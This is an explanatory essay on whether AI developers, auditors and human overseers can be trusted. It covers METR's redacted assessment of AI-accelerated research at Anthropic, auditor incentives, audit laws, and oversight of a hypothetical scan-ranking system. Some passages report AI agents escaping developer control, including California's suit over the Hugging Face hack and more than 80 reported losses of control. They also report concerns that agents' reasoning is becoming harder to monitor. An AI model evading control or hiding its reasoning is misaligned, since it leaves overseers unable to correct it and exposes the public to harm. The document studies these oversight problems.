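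OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to obtain statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are assessing.

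Ahmad's defence is fair for the chosen claims. An assessor checking whether training rewarded deception needs training records much more than Slack. But thezvi points out that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a question that requires talking to staff and reading their messages. Under these terms, assessors could learn a great deal about several models but rather little about the company. The lack of agreed standards also doesn't explain the gap between the promise and the terms, since "employee-like" was Altman's own description.

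### Reading a report without its evidence

On 5 November METR published the results of another investigation at Anthropic, into how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The investigation was separate from the embedded arrangement and began before it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

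METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

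Readers can see little of the evidence behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to achieve it, increasing the risks that worry METR.

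His reason is plausible, and he acknowledged that it also suits Anthropic commercially. Outsiders can't judge whether the company removed more than it needed to.

Readers may conclude that METR, having seen the evidence, believes that progress has roughly doubled. Anthropic let METR state that conclusion, so the redactions did not reverse it. METR may have seen considerably more support for its estimate than it could publish, because Anthropic most wanted to remove material about what makes research faster. The limited public evidence therefore does not suggest that METR's case was weak.

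Readers can't conclude that they would have interpreted the evidence the same way. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports disagreement within METR's team. Thezvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* observes that one could still argue from the public models alone that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. The doubling becomes clear only when METR adds the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

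METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but this finding needs the most caution. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. According to Infobae, METR changed its understanding of the possible obstacles several times during the work and has no confidence in the conclusion.

Suppose an auditor tells the hospital that the scan system passes, but the vendor has redacted the test results. If the hospital knows that the auditor is strict, it can still be 92% confident in the claim. If the auditor is equally likely to be strict or lax, a pass justifies only 83% confidence. The full results would have helped the hospital tell which kind of auditor it had by showing whether the test included faint findings and bedside scans. Without them, the hospital has to judge the auditor by its record.

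Besides criticising Anthropic's February report, METR found that the company's public report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A lax auditor would be less likely to publish such findings, so they are evidence that METR is willing to disagree with the company it assesses. That is a reason to take its agreement on catastrophic risk more seriously, though willingness to disagree doesn't guarantee good judgement.

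Other people's reactions add much less. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she concluded that Anthropic had already passed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Her comparison of the estimate with the policy is useful and anyone can check it, but it doesn't further support the estimate itself. McCandlish saw the internal data and agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but he speaks for the company.

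A second assessor who had the same access but no part in the first report could tell the public more. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing redacted versions of audits and giving the full versions to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator with its own experts could then state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion, without revealing what Anthropic wants to keep from its competitors.

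## How incentives affect whether developers and auditors can be believed

An auditor who has seen all of a company's records may still write a favorable report if a critical one would lose the next contract. A vendor may also advertise a lower miss rate than the one it knows to be true. Before believing either, a hospital should ask what they would gain by misleading it and what they would lose if caught.

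### Why safety may not pay

Suppose a safe scan system is worth $1 million to a hospital and costs its vendor $800,000 to build and support. An unsafe one is worth $400,000, because it still finds most urgent cases, and costs $200,000. If half the systems on the market are safe and hospitals can't tell which from the brochures, they will pay at most the average value of $700,000. At that price, vendors of safe systems would lose $100,000 on every sale, so they leave the market or start cutting corners. Once hospitals realise that only unsafe systems remain, they pay at most $400,000. No safe systems are sold, even though each sale would have left the hospital and vendor $200,000 better off between them.

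Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI companies that spend money on safety teams can't charge more for their products, because buyers can't see the difference. They apply the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons", named after the American slang for a bad used car. Investors have the same difficulty. In a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital, 73% expected companies that take responsible AI more seriously to do better financially, but only 14% thought they themselves were good at assessing the risks.

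The market doesn't have to collapse. In the example, vendors of safe systems can cover their costs if at least two-thirds of the systems on sale are safe. A hospital that runs a silent trial can also measure a system's miss rate and pay more if it is low. The problem is more serious for small clinics that can't run a trial, and for qualities that no trial reveals, such as whether the vendor tests its updates.

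Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its product's weaknesses gives a list of them to regulators, competitors and anyone who might sue, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that exposure. Buyers also can't easily check the disclosures. A vendor that volunteers honest information may therefore be at a disadvantage unless its rivals have to disclose as much.

### When a certificate is a credible signal

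A certificate can separate safe systems from unsafe ones if only vendors of safe systems find it worthwhile to apply. Suppose certified systems sell for $1 million and uncertified ones for $400,000. A vendor of a safe system earns $200,000 with the certificate and can't sell profitably without it. A vendor of an unsafe system earns $200,000 without the certificate and $800,000 with it, so it gains more from passing than the vendor of a safe system does.

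The strict auditor described earlier passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Applying is worth up to 0.95 × $200,000 = $190,000 to the vendor of a safe system and up to 0.20 × $600,000 = $120,000 to the vendor of an unsafe one. If the audit costs $150,000, only the vendor of the safe system will apply. The lax auditor passes 70% of false claims, which makes applying worth up to $420,000 to the vendor of an unsafe system. Any fee high enough to deter that vendor would also deter the vendor of a safe system.

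These figures assume that each vendor makes one sale. A vendor with ten customers gains ten times as much from the same certificate. To deter such vendors from submitting unsafe systems at the same $150,000 fee, the auditor would have to pass fewer than 2.5% of those systems. A certificate that matters to many buyers therefore needs a much stricter auditor than one that matters to a single buyer.

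### What a false claim has to cost

Suppose the vendor can earn an extra $2 million by claiming a miss rate of 1% when it knows the true rate is 3%. If someone finds out, it keeps the $2 million but pays $5 million in fines, compensation and lost business. With a probability p that someone finds out, the vendor's expected profit from the false claim, in millions of dollars, is:

2 − 5p

This is negative only if p, the chance of detection, is greater than 40%. If p is only 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million. If failing the audit cost this vendor the full $5 million, the strict auditor, who catches 80% of false claims, would deter it, but the lax auditor, who catches 30%, would not.

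The formula assumes that the vendor weighs its expected gains and losses and can pay the penalty. A small company with $3 million in assets can't lose more than $3 million, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 67% to deter a false claim, however large the official fine. The person who makes the claim may also collect a bonus and leave before anyone discovers the claim is false. The formula doesn't apply to honest mistakes, since a vendor that believes its own figure sees no penalty to avoid.

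### The auditor that the audited firm pays

An auditor that fails a client may lose years of fees, but it suffers for passing a bad product only if the problem comes to light. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess can end up approving products with little scrutiny, and that they may not be aware of their bias.

Evaluators who work without a fee still have a conflict of interest, because they need the company's permission to examine its next model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in.

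The best evidence on whether different incentives produce more honest audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that the plant hired and paid. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the required samples would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

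Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
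- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

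The researchers also arranged back-checks at plants under the old system and found that it worked badly. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the back-checks found 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as complying.

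The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, where their pay didn't depend on pleasing the plant. So the improvement didn't come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut in emissions. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings,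 the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Only the dirtiest plants changed their behaviour in response to accurate audits, because only they were likely to be penalised. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times. An honest audit therefore posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit.

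The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The parts probably also depend on one another. For example, a flat fee from a central pool achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor. Two years of results also don't show what would happen if auditors and back-checkers came to know each other well enough to collude. Gujarat was satisfied enough to adopt random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that leaves neither the auditor nor the regulator any choice in the matter.

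### What carries over to AI

Back-checks should also work well for the scan system. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the auditor's test cases overnight, which is easier than climbing a factory chimney to repeat a measurement. If an auditor falsified one result, there would be a 20% chance that the second team would recheck it. If the auditor falsified three, there would be a 49% chance that the team would recheck at least one. Random assignment would also stop a vendor from shopping for a lenient auditor, even with only three auditors available.

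Other parts of the Gujarat experiment are harder to copy for AI. Inspectors measure particulates by a standard method and compare them with a legal limit. Nobody has an equally clear way to measure whether a general-purpose model might deceive its developers, so two honest auditors could disagree, and a bonus for matching the back-check might reward an auditor for making the same mistake as the back-checker. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working on the sampled plants in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time at specialised organisations on safety evaluations of frontier AI. Many of them specialise in one kind of risk, so assigning a biosecurity group to investigate hacking would waste its expertise.

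Another obstacle is the time an auditor needs to learn how a company works. Where this is a problem, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. A regulator could assign an AI auditor for three years and guarantee its fee for the whole period, so that the company couldn't dismiss it after the first bad report.

The biggest difference between auditing the Gujarat plants and auditing AI companies is legal. A plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity, though roughly 30% of the plants in the study still submitted none in a given year. An AI company can refuse entry to its assigned auditor unless a law gives the auditor a right to enter.

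### Other ways to pay auditors

Charities and the companies themselves currently fund most assessments of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but recommend only more research, because so little evidence comes from outside Gujarat. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. She compares today's arrangements with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

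| Who pays | What this improves | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Money is easy to find | The company can drop an auditor that fails it |
| A pool run by a regulator | The auditor's income need not depend on the verdict | Political pressure on the regulator may affect which auditors it uses |
| A levy on the industry | A small charge on each company can fund many audits | Large companies may influence the body that spends the money |
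| An insurer | The insurer loses money if the auditor understates a risk | The insurer has little interest in harms it won't have to pay for |
| Buyers | Buyers want to know about faults | Each buyer would rather let another pay |
| Donors | The auditor needs no fee from the company | The auditor still needs the company's permission to enter |

Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. If a company pays into a pool but picks its own auditor, the auditor still has to please the company. Company funding matters much less if a regulator picks the auditor and sets the fee.

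### Audit laws, liability and insurance

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, summarises the laws on AI auditors that three American states passed in 2026. California's SB 813 tells a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for independent verification organisations. Its companion, AB 1405, sets up a public registry and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to be independently audited every year and sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. Virginia only ordered a study of how to license auditors.

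The Illinois law addresses companies that never hire an auditor, and California's laws address incompetent auditors. But a company can still choose the most lenient auditor on a registry. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology also warned, in the Jefferson Public Radio report, that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law.

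Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, which raises the $5 million in the formula above. But large awards deter little if few victims can win them. A patient whose scan waited too long may never learn that software ranked it. Even if she does, she needs lawyers and experts to prove that the delay caused her injury.

Insurance can turn that distant risk into an annual cost for the vendor. Suppose one missed case in ten leads to a $500,000 payout. Across 1,000 urgent patients a year, a vendor that misses 1% would expect one payout, and one that misses 3% would expect three. An insurer that could tell them apart should charge the second vendor about $1 million a year more, which gives that vendor a reason to improve. An insurer that can't tell them apart faces the same lemons problem as the hospital, so it also has a reason to pay for a good audit. Brundage and colleagues want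 governments to settle insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit cover for those risks.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law against unfair business practices. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the suit also calls OpenAI's public promises about safety deceptive. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports an OpenAI spokesperson's response that the suit singles the company out for a problem every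 major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has worked openly to understand and fix it.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 such incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, but the order to change and the loss of profits would probably deter more than the fines.

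No court has ruled on the suit's claims. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports to the attorney general's office, and companies may disclose less if their reports can be used against them. But if courts treat exaggerated safety claims as deception, companies will have more reason to make claims they can support. A duty to report incidents, with heavier penalties for hiding an incident than for the incident itself, would limit the loss of disclosure while keeping the pressure to make supportable claims.

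### A mandate with weak enforcement

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, shows what happens when a law requires audits but nobody checks properly. Employers that use certain automated tools to select staff must publish an independent bias audit every year and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only bias by race and gender. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and flags any result below 0.8. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.7.

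*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that by September 2024 about 25 companies had filed audits, the city had taken no enforcement action, and some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had one.

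These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* gives this discretion as one reason for the low numbers and adds that the city acted only on complaints. But applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

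In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city had about a 6% chance of spotting a violation at a company it examined. At that rate, only a penalty above $170,000 would have deterred an employer that saved $10,000 by skipping the audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

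### Models of developers, regulators and users

New York's experience suggests that regulators need incentives too. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) studies this with evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people copy strategies that have worked well for others. Developers choose whether to build safe systems, regulators choose whether to regulate effectively, and users choose whether to trust a system. Users who don't trust it don't adopt it and get nothing from it.

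In this model, safe development and user trust can spread only if regulators gain from doing their job well. One way is for governments to reward effective regulators, which works if the systems aren't too risky for users. The other is for users to trust AI only when they see that regulators are effective, which works if regulation doesn't cost too much.

The second solution is hard for users to carry out. A state audit covering two years showed that enforcement in New York was poor, which few job applicants could have discovered themselves. Patients can't simply decline to adopt the scan system once their hospital has bought it. The model is more realistic for hospitals, which can refuse to buy it.

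*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had language models play the developers, regulators and users, and got a conflicting result. Incentives for regulators worked when users trusted fully, but conditional trust could weaken cooperation. The outcome depended on which language model was used, so it may reflect the behavior of those models more than that of real regulators.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as checking less often over repeated interactions between users and developers, instead of assuming that people decide once whether to trust. The paper concludes that users should never trust completely, because complete trust would put companies under pressure to shift more and more risk onto users.

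The conclusion holds in a simple version with the hospital. Suppose the vendor saves $100,000 each time it skips the tests on an update, and would lose an $800,000 contract if the hospital noticed. If a recheck always reveals a skipped test, the hospital needs to recheck more than one in eight updates, chosen at random, to deter the vendor from skipping tests. It could safely recheck one in six and avoid most of the work. If it stopped rechecking altogether, the vendor would always save money by skipping the tests. None of these models uses measured gains and losses from real companies, so they are better for identifying which incentives matter than for predicting what anyone will do.

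### Promises without penalties

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A developer that pauses alone may fall behind. Suppose two developers each score 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue, but if only one pauses, it scores 0 and the other scores 4. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paused. A penalty of more than 1 point for continuing would make pausing the better choice. Anthropic's pledge carried no such penalty and did not bind other developers, so its removal is unsurprising.

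People who had relied on the pledge still have a fair complaint, because a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives little protection when it matters. In Anthropic's favour, it changed the text openly. Leaving the pledge in place and quietly ignoring it would have misled people for longer.

The White House accord of September 2026 involves several companies, which should make each less afraid of falling behind. But it is voluntary and has no legal penalties. It asks developers to set up internal controls and bring in outside assessors, without specifying who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore both honour the accord with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the examples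 above support her point, because a company could honour the accord by hiring the lax auditor.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors often depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees have careers to protect. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

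Balesni and Korbak both link their dismissals to their contact with outside safety organisations. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to such organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove that access.

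OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said that a thorough investigation found the three fired employees had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they described in their public letter. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

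Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, partly because it treats employment matters as private, and the researchers have an interest in having their version believed. METR declined to comment. Later events provide a little evidence. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. In November, however, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, though a narrower one than METR had proposed.

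The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking to assessors even if OpenAI was justified. An engineer deciding whether to tell an assessor about an awkward test result doesn't know what the investigation found. She knows that two colleagues who dealt with outside investigators lost their jobs, and that they say those dealings were the reason. OpenAI could reduce employees' fear of dismissal without publishing personal details by giving dismissed staff written reasons and letting an independent person review the evidence. It could also tell the remaining staff exactly what they may say to an assessor.

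## When human oversight makes an AI system safer to rely on

A hospital that still doubts the vendor or its auditor may buy the scan system anyway because it expects a radiologist to check the results. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Oversight makes a system safer to rely on if those people prevent more harm than their own mistakes add, which having a radiologist on duty doesn't guarantee.

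### Approving, monitoring and withdrawing

The hospital could have a radiologist approve every ranking before it takes effect. It could instead have a radiologist watch the queue while the system runs, move any scan that looks misplaced, and switch the sorting off if it malfunctions. Or it could let the system run without daily supervision and have a committee review each month's misses and decide whether to keep using it.

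Requiring a person to approve each decision gives them the chance to stop individual mistakes, but the system is of little use if a radiologist must study every scan first. Monitoring takes less time but works only if problems become visible while someone can still act. A committee that reviews past results meets too late to help a patient whose scan waited last week, but it can detect patterns that nobody would notice in a single shift, such as a 3% miss rate, and it can withdraw the system altogether. A hospital told that a system has human oversight should ask which of these kinds it has.

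### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). This oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Providers can build safeguards into the product, tell the deployer what to put in place, or both.

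The vendor would have to supply the scan system in a way that enables the radiologists overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
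- intervene, or bring it safely to a halt.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for uses such as policing and border control.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the Act requires providers only to enable awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch, because this duty falls on the provider but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. For example, the vendor of an AI system for reading scans can print a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads in an hour. Deployers do have a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training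 and authority.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a system often requires knowing the right answer. This is less of a problem for the hospital, which eventually learns the right answer for most scans, than for an employer that rejects job applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. This would be an improvement, because knowing about a bias doesn't always remove it.

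### What a radiologist needs in order to catch mistakes

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a clearer test than the list in Article 14. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argues that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to do this.

Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. A radiologist who moves a scan to the front of the queue has this power only if somebody then reads the scan. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. A comment box would also be a pseudo-option if nobody read the comments.

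Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well. The radiologist needs to see the scan as well as its label, and to know that the system does worse on scans from portable machines. She should also know what information the system received, because a system given only the image couldn't take account of a referral note that mentions sudden chest pain. Sterz and colleagues observe that Article 14 covers understanding a system's output but leaves out its input.

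Seeing the ranking first can also affect what she notices, because people tend to look for evidence that supports a suggestion. Judging for herself before she sees it should reduce this effect, but it takes longer, and people are less willing to accept systems that make them think first.

Self-control includes being able to keep paying attention. Suppose one scan in 20 is urgent, and an AI system misses 1% of urgent scans and wrongly marks 10% of the others as urgent. A radiologist who double-checks the scans not marked urgent will come across about one urgent scan in every 1,700, and hardly anyone could stay alert for that. Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational to focus on other things. A long run without visible failures can produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness". So as a system improves,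 people may find its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A radiologist whose bonus depends on how many scans she reads has a reason to accept the system's rankings without checking them carefully. Holding her accountable by having her explain her decisions may make her more careful, but if she has to file a report only when she overrules the system, she may let a doubtful ranking stand. The hospital could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including ones where she agreed with the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that motivating, satisfying work may encourage fitting intentions, though it may not be enough when someone has a conflict of interest.

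Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting. Their conditions can therefore help the hospital find out why oversight might fail, but it still has to measure how many of the AI system's misses its radiologists catch.

### How much a second reader adds

Suppose the system misses 1% of urgent cases, a radiologist working alone misses 10%, and the hospital treats a scan as urgent if either of them says so. A patient then waits in the slow queue only if both miss the case:

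P(both miss) = P(system misses) × P(radiologist misses, given that the system missed)

If the radiologist's errors are independent of the system's, she misses 10% of the urgent scans it misses, the same rate as for urgent scans in general. But she may well do worse on the scans the system misses.

| How the radiologist does on the scans the system missed | Urgent cases missed | Patients left waiting, out of 10,000 urgent cases |
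|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews them | 1% | 100 |
| She misses 10% of them | 0.1% | 10 |
| She misses half of them | 0.5% | 50 |
| She always follows the system | 1% | 100 |

Her overall miss rate of 10% isn't enough to determine whether 10 patients or 50 will be left waiting. Her errors can overlap with the system's because some scans are hard for everyone, or because the system's ranking influences her. Reading the scans without seeing the ranking would remove only the second cause.

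The hospital can investigate by slipping 20 old scans that the system missed into her normal work. She would miss six or more of these scans about 1% of the time if her errors were independent of the system's, and about 98% of the time if she misses half of the scans that the system misses. Giving another 20 such scans to radiologists who can't see the ranking would help show how much of the problem is automation bias.

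In the table, the radiologist only moves scans up. If she can also move them down, and wrongly does so for 1% of the 9,900 urgent scans that the system marked correctly, 99 more patients go into the slow queue. Adding the 50 whom both she and the system missed brings the total to 149, compared with 100 if she had not reviewed the scans. The hospital could let one radiologist move a scan up but require two to move it down.

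Review also takes time. At 30 seconds a scan, checking the whole slow queue would take about 16 hours for each urgent patient found if the errors were independent, and about 29 hours if she missed half. Choosing which scans to check would be better. In the earlier example, scans from portable bedside machines made up a fifth of the total but accounted for six of the ten misses. If urgent cases are equally common in both groups, checking only the bedside scans would take a fifth of the time and cover 60% of the misses.

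The system could also choose which scans people review, by referring the ones it is unsure about. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, it takes effect automatically; otherwise, a person decides. Limiting people to the proposed answers has improved accuracy on certain tasks. But nobody would review a scan that the system got confidently wrong, so the hospital should also check a random sample of the confident rankings.

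### What experiments have found

Experiments with people and AI suggest that the overlap and the wrong corrections are problems in practice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experimental studies, most of them on AI that predates today's generative systems. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). Combinations did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

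The same researchers later repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53, so a typical combination would outscore about 70% of people working alone. Only 171 of the results also included the AI on its own. In those, combinations again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.35.

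In the worked example, the system is much better than the radiologist at finding urgent cases, so these results are a warning against letting her overrule it freely. They don't show that oversight is useless, because most of these experiments measured ordinary performance on a task, and an overseer who slightly lowers average performance might still prevent a rare disaster. Results varied enormously between experiments. The 2026 analysis excludes simple classifiers, so it applies better to the system's chat window than to its rankings. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work and acknowledge that errors may remain.

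The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The comparison is exploratory and can't establish cause, but it somewhat supports having radiologists take over the bedside scans instead of rechecking everything.

Neither analysis isolates automation bias. A human-AI combination can underperform because people accept bad advice or reject good advice, and these problems have different remedies. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who meet a system's errors in training get better at spotting them later. Practice on cases the system got wrong is therefore more promising than another warning for a radiologist who accepts too much of its advice. A radiologist who rejects too much needs to see how often the system was right when she overruled it.

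### False security and misplaced blame

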